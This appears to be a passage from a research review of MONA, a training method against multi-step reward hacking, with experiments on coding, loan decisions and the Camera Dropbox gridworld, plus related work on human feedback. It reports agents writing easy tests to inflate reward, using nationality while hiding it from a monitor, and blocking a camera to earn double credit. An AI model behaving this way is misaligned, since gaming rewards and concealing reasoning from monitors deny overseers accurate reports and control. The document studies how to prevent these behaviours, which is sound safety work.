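Lindner defended the overseer's bias as realistic because a person who can't judge tests perfectly would still find it odd to see the same one ten times. The experiment therefore supports MONA for overseers with at least a rough sense of what good work looks like. That rough sense wasn't enough to stop the ordinary agent from writing easy tests. In the example, easy tests would still score higher overall, by 1.8 to 1.63, even if the test score counted as much as the code score.

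### Deciding loans without nationality

For the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues generated fictional applications for $5,000 loans, each giving the applicant's age, gender, nationality, income, expenses, occupation and education. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30 per cent of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Nationality therefore predicted the label perfectly, income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time, and the other details did not help predict it.

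The agent summarized the application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read the summary and deducted up to 1 point for any direct or indirect reference to nationality. The agent's decision earned 1 point if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

An agent that ignores nationality can do no better than follow the applicant's finances, which gives an expected reward of

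$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4$$

An agent that uses nationality can be right every time and earn 1.0, while one that guesses earns 0 on average. Over five runs with each method, the MONA agent scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored well above that. The monitor deducted almost nothing from either score.

To check what the agents were relying on, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply while the MONA agent's hardly changed, so the ordinary agent had used nationality despite the monitor.

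The MONA agent scored 0.6 below a perfect score, entirely because some decisions can't be predicted without using nationality. It scored almost as well as the best agent that follows the rule. This result is more precise than the one for coding because the best permissible score is known exactly.

The data can't show whether the 0.6 counts as a loss, because that depends on what the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the lower-scoring agent because it is fairer. Suppose the perfect predictor had instead been the applicant's existing debts, and an overseer had mistakenly discouraged mentioning them. An agent that obeyed would have earned the same 0.4, but the missing 0.6 would have been a real loss.

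### Useful summaries that nobody rewarded

Filan found the MONA agent's success odd because the agent needed the right information in its summaries to make good decisions, but nothing rewarded it for including that information. The monitor's score depended only on references to nationality, and the reward for the decision didn't reach the summary.

Lindner thought the task was simply easy. Each application contained perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything that seemed to matter. He expected performance to drop if the application were long and the summary had to be short.

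A model that included the applicant's income and expenses in only half of its summaries would earn an average reward of 0.2, with 0.4 when it included them and 0 when it had to guess. Ordinary training would reinforce the more informative summaries because they led to better decisions. MONA would leave the average at around 0.2 because the monitor would score both kinds of summary the same.

Lindner's remedy was to have an overseer also judge whether the summary contained everything relevant to the decision. The researchers had expected to need this and were surprised that MONA worked without it. The remedy requires the overseer to know what is relevant. That is easy for a loan, but Byrnes doubts an overseer would know it for an aeroplane.

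The coding task depended even less on a good first step, because the agent could still see the original problem when it wrote its program and could write a correct one however poor its tests were. Bad tests hurt true performance mainly by letting bad programs earn high reward. In the loan task, the agent couldn't recover from a bad summary because it never saw the application again, but the model could already write good summaries. Neither task required an early step whose value the agent could have learned only from that step's results.

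### How the choice of tasks affected the comparison

Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out multi-step reward hacking. In both, ordinary training gave the model an opportunity to cheat that MONA was designed to remove. Lindner told Filan that the observed reward was misspecified in every case they studied, and that MONA helps performance in such cases. The results show that MONA can improve true performance, but not how often it would.

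The researchers also tried a task where agents failed to learn the unwanted strategy under ordinary training. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the winner of each earned its private spending limit minus the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both could profit by taking turns winning at a very low price. The researchers expected the agents to learn this collusion under ordinary training, but to bid up to their limits under MONA, which trained them on one auction at a time.

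The ordinary agents tried colluding and earned more when it worked, but they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the complicated training setup was the cause, and they reported the result in an appendix as inconclusive. The two main experiments are therefore ones where ordinary training managed to exploit its longer horizon. When it can't, MONA has less cheating to prevent but also gives up less performance, because ordinary training may miss good long-term strategies for the same reason it misses bad ones.

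The researchers also complicated the comparison by telling the coding agent to program badly. Gemini models had already trained so much on similar problems that more training wouldn't have improved their code, and the instruction left the model room to improve. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction probably had subtle effects on what the model explored and learned.

Much of the MONA agent's improvement may therefore have come from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed. Farquhar and colleagues write that without the prompt, ordinary training still taught the model to cheat, while MONA taught it nothing new. MONA still led to better true performance, because ordinary training made a competent model worse at programming and MONA did not. But this result is weak evidence that approval can teach an agent skills it doesn't already have.

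With only two steps, an overseer's errors also had little chance to accumulate, and the agent never had to carry out a long plan. Lindner said his team had hoped for realistic demonstrations and started with much more complex versions of the coding task. He thought those versions would be much easier to train on by the time of the interview, in 2025. He also thought that measuring the trade-off between safety and performance would require a setting where people really want to build the best possible agent.

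### When the outcome reward is sound

The coding experiment measures the combined effect of avoiding reward hacking and missing good strategies, and the gain from avoiding hacking was larger than the loss from missed strategies. If the outcome reward were sound, there would be no hacking to avoid, so nothing would offset any loss.

Researchers could measure how much performance MONA loses in the coding experiment by training an ordinary agent on the held-out tests and comparing it with a MONA agent whose programs were graded on the same tests. The loan experiment comes closer to measuring this loss. If the applications had never mentioned nationality, the outcome reward would have suited the designers' purpose, and no method could have earned more than 0.4. The MONA agent nearly reached that score, so it lost very little on a task where the first step was easy.

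Later work on MONA itself hasn't filled this gap. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* uses only the gridworld and suggests applying the method to problems such as ordering medical tests, evaluating self-driving cars and automating research. In each case, an agent might game a metric, so the experiments would again measure the benefit together with any loss in performance.

The closest evidence on sound rewards comes from researchers who wanted cheaper training for coding models. In multi-turn code generation, a model writes a program, sees a test that it failed, and tries again. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, point out that a bad attempt doesn't stop the model from writing a correct program on its next turn. They call such a task one-step recoverable. The long-run cost of choosing program *a* instead of the best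 one is then just the immediate difference in reward:

$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

The program with the highest immediate reward is therefore also the best in the long run, so a myopic agent can find it without approval. By contrast, a patch is better than a redesign by 1 immediately but worse by 2 overall.

Jain and colleagues trained a separate model to score programs, then fine-tuned the coding model on the programs that scored highest. They compared this with fine-tuning on whole sequences of attempts that ended in success. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method solved 62.3 per cent of the problems in one benchmark, against 57.7 per cent for the alternative. On another benchmark it did slightly worse, at 57.9 per cent against 59.8. Because neither method was multi-turn reinforcement learning, these results don't measure what a model loses by ignoring later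 reward.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *COBALT*. They recorded a model making up to three attempts at each programming problem and cut the recordings into partial histories. During training, the model read one of these histories and wrote only the next program. Its reward was the share of hidden tests that this program passed, so nothing on later turns could reinforce the program.

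On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, training that ignored later reward raised the success rate of one 8-billion-parameter model by 9.0 percentage points to 31.7 per cent, and that of another by 6.2 points to 38.5 per cent. The models did at least as well as models trained with two forms of multi-turn reinforcement learning, so ignoring later reward did not measurably worsen performance on this task. They also kept improving their programs when given up to eight attempts, although they had trained with at most three.

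Chen and colleagues selected their data to suit the method, keeping a recording only if it contained at least one correct program. The model therefore trained on problems where recovery was known to be possible. They didn't need an overseer, because running the hidden tests immediately showed how good each program was. The first step of a redesign has no such tests, so it would still need an overseer.

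## How accurate approval has to be

An overseer who judges the first step of a redesign will sometimes be wrong. We can learn little from the language-model experiments about how much this matters, because each task had only two steps and the researchers never varied the quality of the overseer. They did vary it in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent can block a camera to get credit for two boxes instead of one. Farquhar and colleagues call this environment "actually toy" in their blog post, but it is small enough that they could calculate an agent's behaviour exactly for any combination of approval quality and optimization horizon.

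### The game and its two rewards

The board is a 4×4 grid. The hole is in the bottom left corner, and the camera is just outside the bottom right corner and points along the bottom row. Each episode starts with the agent in a random position and two boxes in the four central cells. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box against the top or right-hand wall can never reach the hole. If the camera never detects a box entering the hole, the episode ends after 50 steps.

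To cheat, the agent blocks the view with one box in the bottom row, pushes the other box in unseen, and then pushes in the first.

Besides the observed reward, which adds 1 for each box and subtracts 0.01 for each step, Farquhar and colleagues defined an ideal reward that the agent never received. This gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, so the second box cancels out the first. If the honest route took 6 steps and the hack took 15, the rewards would be:

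| Behaviour | Steps | Observed reward | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in one box | 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both | 15 | 1.85 | −0.15 |
| Pushes in neither | 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

To create an overseer, the researchers calculated an expert policy from the ideal reward, which pushes in exactly one box. The approval for a move was the total reward this expert would collect from the resulting position. Lindner told Filan that they calculated this total with the flawed observed reward. The approval still doesn't encourage cheating, because the expert never tries to push in a second box. Blocking the camera brings the expert no closer to finishing, so it earns no more approval than any other wasted move.

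This overseer is perfect. To simulate mistakes, the researchers added random errors to its approval. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε.

### How large the errors were

Most moves in this game matter very little. A move in the right direction leaves the expert one step closer to finishing and a move in the wrong direction one step further away, so their approvals differ by only 0.02. But pushing the last usable box against the wrong wall turns success into failure, which lowers approval by about 1 or more.

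Suppose an agent with a horizon of one step chooses between two moves whose true scores differ by *g*, and the errors in their approvals are independent. The probability that it chooses the better move is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Standard deviation of errors (ε) | Ordinary move (*g* = 0.02) | Move that could ruin the last box (*g* = 1) |
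|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 56% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 78% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested a noise level of 0.9, among others. At that level, an agent with a one-step horizon chooses between ordinary moves almost at random, and it makes the ruinous choice about 22 per cent of the time when that choice is available. By contrast, the general error bounds guarantee that the agent will choose the better of two ordinary moves only if every error is below 0.01.

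### What happened as noise and horizon changed

The researchers varied the horizon from one step to all 50. For each starting position, they recorded whether the agent failed, did the intended task or cheated. They used value iteration, which finds the exact best plan by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Any failure therefore came from poor approval or a short horizon, not from too little training.

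With perfect approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did the intended task. As the horizon grew, the agent cheated from more and more starting positions, and eventually from all of them.

When approval was noisy, agents with short horizons often failed and needed a longer horizon to perform well. But even when the noise was large, the researchers could find an intermediate horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. Lindner said a horizon of roughly five to 15 steps was fine. He hadn't expected noise to do so little damage.

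Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that even inaccurate approval can work is true of the hybrid with several steps of lookahead, but noise reduced performance at MONA's own horizon of one step. An overseer therefore needs to be much more accurate if developers want the full protection of one-step training.

### Why noise narrows the safe range

A longer horizon helps because measured rewards can then guide some of the choices that the overseer's approval would otherwise have to guide. Suppose the agent gets no approval in the example above, where the honest route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15. With a horizon of 5, it can't find any route to a reward, so every plan has the same penalty of 0.05 and it has no reason to prefer one. With a horizon of 6, it finds that it can get a box into the hole. With a horizon of 15 or more, it also finds that blocking the camera lets it get a second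 box in, so it chooses the hack.

Without approval, the safe range in this example is from 6 to 14 steps. Perfect approval extends it to 1 to 14, because the overseer can guide the agent before the hole comes within its horizon. With noisy approval, the agent needs a longer horizon to make up for bad guidance, so the lower limit rises. Lindner explained that the upper limit hardly changes, because it depends mainly on how many steps the hack takes to pay off.

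A developer who wants one horizon for every starting position has even fewer to choose from. If the honest route takes 10 steps from one position and the hack takes 9 from another, then without approval, no single horizon is long enough for the honest route and short enough to prevent the hack. Good approval solves this problem by letting the developer use a short horizon everywhere.

When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it was better at avoiding the hack than an agent with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9). They don't explain this difference in detail, but the structure of the game suggests a reason. Random errors can lead an agent to block the camera by accident. If that completes the first 5 steps of a 15-step hack, the reward for the second box is only 10 steps away, so a horizon of 10 is enough to make the rest of the hack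 attractive. Noise may therefore somewhat lower the longest horizon that avoids the hack, as well as raising the shortest one that solves the task.

The researchers also varied the size of the board. On a larger board, both the honest route and the hack take more steps, so both limits rise and the overall pattern stays the same.

Making only the hack harder is more helpful. In another version, the researchers replaced the two solid boxes with four semi-translucent ones, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started to cheat. A developer could then use a longer horizon to compensate for a less accurate overseer. But this requires knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes. Developers won't know that number for a real task, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

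### Training with perfect approval

Value iteration is practical only when there are few enough states to list. So the researchers also trained neural networks on the game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that gradually improves a policy through trial and error. They ran ten trials of ordinary PPO and ten of MONA with perfect approval.

Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, reports the final figures from the data they released in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He read these figures from the released data and did not repeat the full training runs. The last two columns below follow from his percentages and leave out the cost of steps:

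| Training | Cheated | Did the intended task | Failed | Average observed reward | Average ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MONA gave up almost half the observed reward but performed almost perfectly by the designers' standard. This case was favourable because the approval came from an expert that already solved the task. Lindner acknowledged that this was cheating in a sense, since the researchers could simply have trained an agent to imitate the expert. The result shows that a network can learn the whole task from perfect approval with a one-step horizon, but not that it could surpass its overseer.

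Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the MONA agents avoided cheating only because they never discovered the hack. They started MONA training from a policy that always cheated. The agent gave up the hack and learned the intended task in about as many steps as it had needed from scratch, and all three trials gave similar results. Perfect approval can therefore correct cheating as well as prevent it, although the researchers didn't report the same test with noisy approval.

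### Random and consistent errors

Filan pointed out that people's mistakes have a structure, unlike random noise added to correct judgements, so the same kind of mistake tends to recur. Lindner agreed that random noise is "a pretty benign noise model". He expected dangerous hacks to be subtle and hard to stumble upon, so random approval would seldom lead an agent into one. He thought even approval based on a policy that moves at random would probably be fine.

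A small consistent error could do more damage than a large random one. If the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent with a one-step horizon still picks the better of two ordinary moves about 61 per cent of the time, so it tends to drift towards the hole. Now suppose the overseer likes tidy boards and always adds 0.05 to its rating of any move that pushes a box into the bottom row. This is more than the 0.02 difference between a better and a worse ordinary move, so the agent chooses wrongly whenever the worse move is the one that pushes a box into the bottom row. It may end up blocking the camera, even though the overseer doesn't want a second box in the hole.

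Lindner considers it an open question whether people have biases that reward the first steps of a hack, but he guesses that they mostly don't. He expects the more common biases to make overseers less competent without pushing agents towards hacks, and he thinks a somewhat longer horizon could make up for those biases. In the tidy-board example, though, a longer horizon might make things worse, because the bias has already brought the agent closer to the second box.

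Lindner also hopes that people will correct a bias once someone points it out. If an agent can show the overseer that another choice would have been better, and the overseer learns from this, the overseer needn't repeat the mistake. The noise experiments can't test whether people would learn this way, because the simulated overseer never learns.

He suggested that research on biases in human feedback for chatbots could help, since training chatbots on that feedback already resembles MONA. He also said that studying noisy approval in language models would have been possible but taken months longer.

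### Approval from a trained classifier

Heath's own experiments, published in March 2026, tested more realistic errors. He replaced the perfect overseer with two logistic classifiers, simple statistical models trained on examples consisting of a time, a board position and a move. One estimated the probability that the episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in cheating. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second, so estimates of 60 and 10 per cent would give an approval of 0.5.

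Errors in this kind of approval are likely to be systematic. A logistic classifier computes a weighted sum of its input features. Unless those features describe the relative positions of the agent, boxes and hole, the classifier will have difficulty learning that pushing left is correct in one position and wrong in another, and it will make the same mistake in many similar positions.

The design also gives the overseer information that MONA is meant to do without, because the second classifier has to learn what leads to cheating. Both classifiers learn from outcomes, which approval isn't supposed to depend on. Subtracting the probability of cheating reduces the danger in a game whose only hack is already known, but wouldn't help with a hack nobody had labelled.

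Heath tried horizons of one and four steps, 512 or 2,048 examples for the classifiers, several ways of calibrating their probabilities, and training runs of 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps. None of the agents trained on learned approval returned to heavy cheating, but most failed at the task. The best run used a one-step horizon, 512 examples and 1,536 training steps. Its agent never cheated and did the intended task 11.9 per cent of the time.

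The difference between 99.9 and 11.9 per cent reflects training time as well as learned approval. The agents with perfect approval trained for about a million steps, roughly 650 times as many as the 1,536 steps used with learned approval. An episode can last 50 steps, so 1,536 steps is only about 31 full-length episodes. A neural network would be unlikely to master the game in that time, however good its overseer was.

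The agent's average ideal reward of −0.363 also suggests that it had learned very little, since an agent that always fails gets −0.50. If every unsuccessful episode lasted the full 50 steps, the successful ones must have earned about 0.65 on average, so they took about 35 steps. On a board this small, the agent was probably wandering for much of that time before it pushed a box in.

For the same reason, the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The hack takes longer than the honest task and requires pushing in both boxes, so an agent that can seldom push in one is unlikely to manage it. Heath acknowledges this and attributes the poor performance mainly to insufficient training. He also says the classifiers' signal may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, good or bad.

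Other differences make the comparison even less reliable. Heath used a different type of neural network, ran four copies of the game in parallel and rescaled the rewards. He ran most configurations only once, so luck could explain some of the differences between them. Choosing the best of many runs also tends to exaggerate how well that configuration would do if run again.

### What a fair comparison would need

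The simplest improvement would be to train an agent with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps, using Heath's network and settings. If it also succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, learned approval would not have lowered the success rate at that stage of training. An ordinary agent trained for 1,536 steps would show whether there had been any cheating to prevent, and an untrained agent would show how often boxes fall into the hole by chance. Each condition would need several runs with different random seeds.

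Short runs can't show how an agent trained with learned approval eventually behaves, so researchers would also have to train for something like a million steps. Heath notes that the agent might then recover the missing performance or begin to cheat. Cheating is a real possibility because longer training gives the agent more opportunity to find moves that the classifiers wrongly rate highly.

Camera Dropbox also allows a test that avoids the problem of training time. Researchers could put the classifiers' scores into the value iteration program that Farquhar and colleagues used for their noise experiments. This would exactly calculate the best behaviour under learned approval at every horizon from 1 to 50. Any remaining gap would come from the approval itself, and researchers could see whether a longer horizon closed it before the agent started to cheat.

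They should also measure how often the classifiers rank the best move first in the positions that the trained agent actually reaches. Those positions may be quite different from the ones in the classifiers' examples, so a classifier that is accurate on its examples could be inaccurate there.

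## How step-by-step feedback compares with training on outcomes

The overseers in Camera Dropbox were formulas and small statistical models. People trained agents by rating individual actions long before MONA, and other researchers have trained language models on single steps because it takes fewer resources or is more stable than training on whole episodes. No published experiment seems to have compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on a large everyday task, so these studies provide the closest measurements available.

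An agent trained step by step can do worse than one trained on outcomes because its step scores may be inaccurate, or because it may face situations after training that it never met during training. Both problems can occur with any optimization horizon. MONA deliberately adds another cause by preventing later rewards from reinforcing the steps that led to them.

### People rating single actions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it just did or another to disapprove. From these ratings the agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts how much the person would approve of action *a* in state *s*. It then always takes the action with the highest prediction:

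$$\text{action in state } s = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

The TAMER agent never sees the game's score, and it doesn't add up the approval it expects in future. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. This also makes learning easier, because the agent only has to work out which action in the last few seconds the person was reacting to, rather than which of many earlier moves led to a result. Unlike MONA, TAMER uses only approval, with no immediate reward from the task.

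Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where each action was the placement of one piece. The trainers had practised in two earlier runs, and at least a quarter of them couldn't program. Knox and Stone compared their agents with published results for agents trained on the game's score:

| Method | Learned from | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
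| TAMER | Human approval | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | Game score | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | Game score | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | Game score | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | Game score | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than any other method, but the best agent trained on the score eventually cleared almost 8,900 times as many lines as TAMER. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better.

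The huge gap at the peak is weak evidence about the effect of myopia. The two best methods search for a whole policy that scores well over many games, rather than passing reward back from one move to an earlier one. When Knox and Stone tried Sarsa(λ), a standard method that does pass reward back, it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Policy iteration did much better, but it started from hand-chosen settings that already cleared about 30 lines per game. A long horizon therefore didn't guarantee better Tetris play than training on approval. The trainers had also given feedback for only a few games, to an agent with a very simple model of their preferences.

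Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, gives a fairer comparison because the TAMER agents and the ordinary ones used the same kind of model. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes. On average, these agents did better than a Sarsa(λ) agent tuned to learn within three episodes. They also beat one tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both ordinary agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone concluded that human ratings produce a good policy quickly, but that well-tuned training on the task's own reward reaches a higher peak.

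*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network that could learn from images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving around 1,000 ratings. After about seven minutes, the average agent scored better than the average trainer, and by the end six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Two standard methods trained on the game's score learned nothing useful in the same time. Even with 50 to 100 million steps of training, such methods had failed to learn the game well, probably because Bowling rarely gives reward.

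This is some of the best evidence for Lindner's view that people can judge actions they couldn't have produced. The agents also beat an earlier method that learned from human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to bowling being hard to do but easy to criticize. However, bowling requires little long-term planning. A player aims the ball, releases it and can spin it once, and seldom has to give something up on one throw to do better on a later one.

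The trainers also tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell before giving a rating. Each rating applied to the agent's actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, a span of 76 frames at 20 frames per second. If a whole throw counts as one step, MONA allows this, because the fallen pins are the step's immediate result. But if each frame is a step, the ratings depended on outcomes and reinforced actions taken dozens of steps earlier. TAMER's results therefore support rating actions in meaningful chunks more than rating every tiny movement in advance.

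### What happens when ratings add up

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) later studied agents that treat human ratings as ordinary reward and add them up over future steps. Much as in the comparisons by Farquhar and colleagues, the feedback always comes from a person and the horizon changes. One difference is that a trainer who watches an agent learn can adjust to it.

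Knox and Stone had people recruited online train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They varied the robot's horizon by setting the discount factor γ to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had a map of the maze and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so it almost always carried out the best plan for its current horizon. Each session ended when the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

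The robots with short horizons did best, and performance fell as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, but γ = 0 still had a statistically significant advantage over 0.9 and 1, though not over 0.7.

The problem was that people like to give praise. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, even when the agent was playing Tetris terribly. A robot that adds up praise can collect it by walking in circles, while reaching the water ends the episode and the praise with it. Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits". If circling earns an average of 0.5 per move, its total value is

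$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

A robot next to the water compares this with the rating it expects for stepping in:

| Discount factor γ | Value of walking in circles | Rating needed for reaching the water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | more than 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | more than 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5 | more than 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | more than 50 |
| 1 | unlimited | no rating is high enough |

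After training, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained at least one such loop. Knox and Stone also trained new agents on the recorded ratings from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. The new agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 sets of ratings at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Those trainers had been rating myopic agents, so they had no reason to avoid rewarding loops. Some trainers in the maze task did adapt. Most of those training long-horizon robots punished more than they praised, and one whose robot used γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

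The ratings already reflected where a move would lead, so adding them up counted the same progress again on every lap. Ngo's conversion from approval to ordinary reward prevents this by subtracting the value of the next state from each rating, but people who give ratings by pressing keys don't do this subtraction. Developers who use process supervision could have the same problem if they train on the total of the step scores and those scores are generous.

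Short horizons lost this advantage when Knox and Stone changed the task. Reaching the water now sent the robot back to the start and the ratings continued, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. With 20 to 23 trainers per group, performance was about the same for every γ below 1, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success.

In two further tests, the short-horizon robots coped less well with new situations. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned to reach the water reliably and started them from each of ten squares off the best route. Robots with higher discount factors (γ) found the water more often, and 18 of the 19 with γ at 0.99 found it from all ten squares. Knox and Stone then blocked the best route just before the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none with a lower γ.

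A myopic robot learns which move its trainer likes in each square. If it reaches a square where it has had little feedback, it can rely only on ratings from nearby squares. A robot with a long horizon can learn that the water itself is valuable and plan a new route there. Knox and Stone point out that this could let an agent discover a better policy than its trainer had in mind, the kind of discovery Byrnes and Ngo expect MONA to miss. But these robots planned with an accurate map. The test also doesn't fully separate the effect of the horizon from that of experience, since robots with different horizons may have visited different squares during training.

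The long-horizon robots needed to plan well to get these benefits. When Knox and Stone gave them a planner that mostly considered nearby squares, as an agent in a large task would have to, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 moves to 250. The planner kept assigning high values to familiar squares because praise had accumulated there. In one version of the task with a pit to avoid, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one, apparently because it was worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone recommended short horizons for practical applications at the time and long ones for research into more capable agents.

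### Ratings of single chat responses

Lindner told Filan that training on human preferences for single chat responses is already close to MONA. For a research agent, he suggested letting it work for an hour instead of a day and then judging whether its approach is good. In a conversation, the corresponding choice is whether to judge one reply or the whole exchange.

Shani and colleagues (2024) tested the second option in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. In one of their tasks, a model played a teacher guiding a student through a topic, and the training preferences compared complete conversations. Their method outperformed standard preference training. Some of the improvement may come from better information, because a judge who reads the whole conversation can see whether an early question helped the student, while someone judging the question alone has to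 guess. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of more accurate feedback.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is closer to MONA, because it rewards each response for its likely effect on the rest of the conversation. The researchers had a second model play the user, simulated how the conversation might continue after a response, and scored the result. A model trained this way can learn that asking a question now saves corrections later. On average, the trained models did 18.5 per cent better on their tasks than the baselines. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher and users spent 10.4 per cent less time.

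These figures show that rewarding one response at a time can improve long conversations if the reward accounts for each response's predicted effect on later turns. They don't show how much performance is lost by not training on the outcomes of real conversations, because the main baselines were the original model with and without extra instructions, not a model trained that way. The method may also weaken MONA's protection. Lindner warned Filan that a perfect simulator of the future would let outcome reward leak into approval. A response that pleases the simulated user by misleading them gets a higher score, even though no real user has seen it.

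### Marking the steps of a mathematical argument

Mathematics gives researchers a clear outcome to train on, since a program can usually check the final answer. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with feedback on each line of the solution. On school-level problems, the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on answers alone required less labelling. But models trained only on answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. With the best methods, 3.4 per cent of solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0 per cent in the best earlier work.

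So feedback on steps did little harm to the measured outcome and improved something the outcome didn't measure. MONA's coding experiment had a similar pattern, although there the cause was an agent that had learned to write easy tests. The school problems were short, however, and someone who knows the subject can check each line without knowing how the solution will end.

By 2025 researchers were training models to produce much longer arguments, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had given up on step-level reward models for its reasoning model, rewarding correct final answers instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives three reasons for dropping step-level reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a model trained against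 a learned step grader ends up exploiting the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader takes more computation and complicates the process.

These objections are to step scores and don't depend on how far back reward travels. They would apply to a MONA overseer too, and the last is a form of single-step reward hacking. But DeepSeek's decision is poor evidence that MONA would do badly on tasks that lack a reliable final check. A correct answer in mathematics is nearly as well defined as a win in Go, so less can go wrong when training on outcomes. In 2026, Zhang still described methods that give one score to a whole episode as widely used.

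Researchers can score steps automatically by having a model continue from each step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this method for MONA because it depends on the observed consequences of the step. Much of the work on step-level feedback is therefore closer to outcome training than it looks. Its successes don't show that training on human approval works, because the scoring doesn't require anyone to understand why a step is good.

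Lindner was also concerned that reasoning models might learn to hide the reasoning that earns them reward if training rewards each step for looking good while still optimizing for the final result. The ordinary agent in the loan experiment similarly hid the applicant's nationality. He thought it was too early to say how often this happens in reasoning models.

### Training phone agents on steps and on episodes

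The largest measured gap comes from agents that operate phones and websites by looking at screenshots and tapping or typing. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5VL model in several ways on the same recordings of experts completing tasks.

In single-step training, the model saw the expert's earlier actions and chose the next one. It earned up to 1 point: 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, 0.4 for the right type of action and 0.5 for an exact match with the expert. Later steps did not affect this reward. In the alternative, which Lu and colleagues call semi-online training, the model worked through a simulated episode and saw its own earlier actions and reasoning. If its action matched the expert's, the next screen came from the recording. If not, a program could substitute the expert's action to continue the episode. Training then reinforced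 each action based partly on rewards from later steps.

The table also includes a version trained simply to imitate the experts. The first column gives the percentage of individual steps the model got right on a separate test, and the others give the percentage of whole tasks it completed:

| Training | Correct single steps | AndroidWorld | General phone tasks | Web tasks on a phone | Simple website tasks |
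|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 14.9 | 50.5 | 28.8 | 54.0 |
| Imitation | 56.1 | 21.7 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 46.7 |
| Single steps | 59.0 | 15.7 | 54.6 | 19.8 | 53.3 |
| Simulated episodes | 66.8 | 30.4 | 70.2 | 36.3 | 57.6 |

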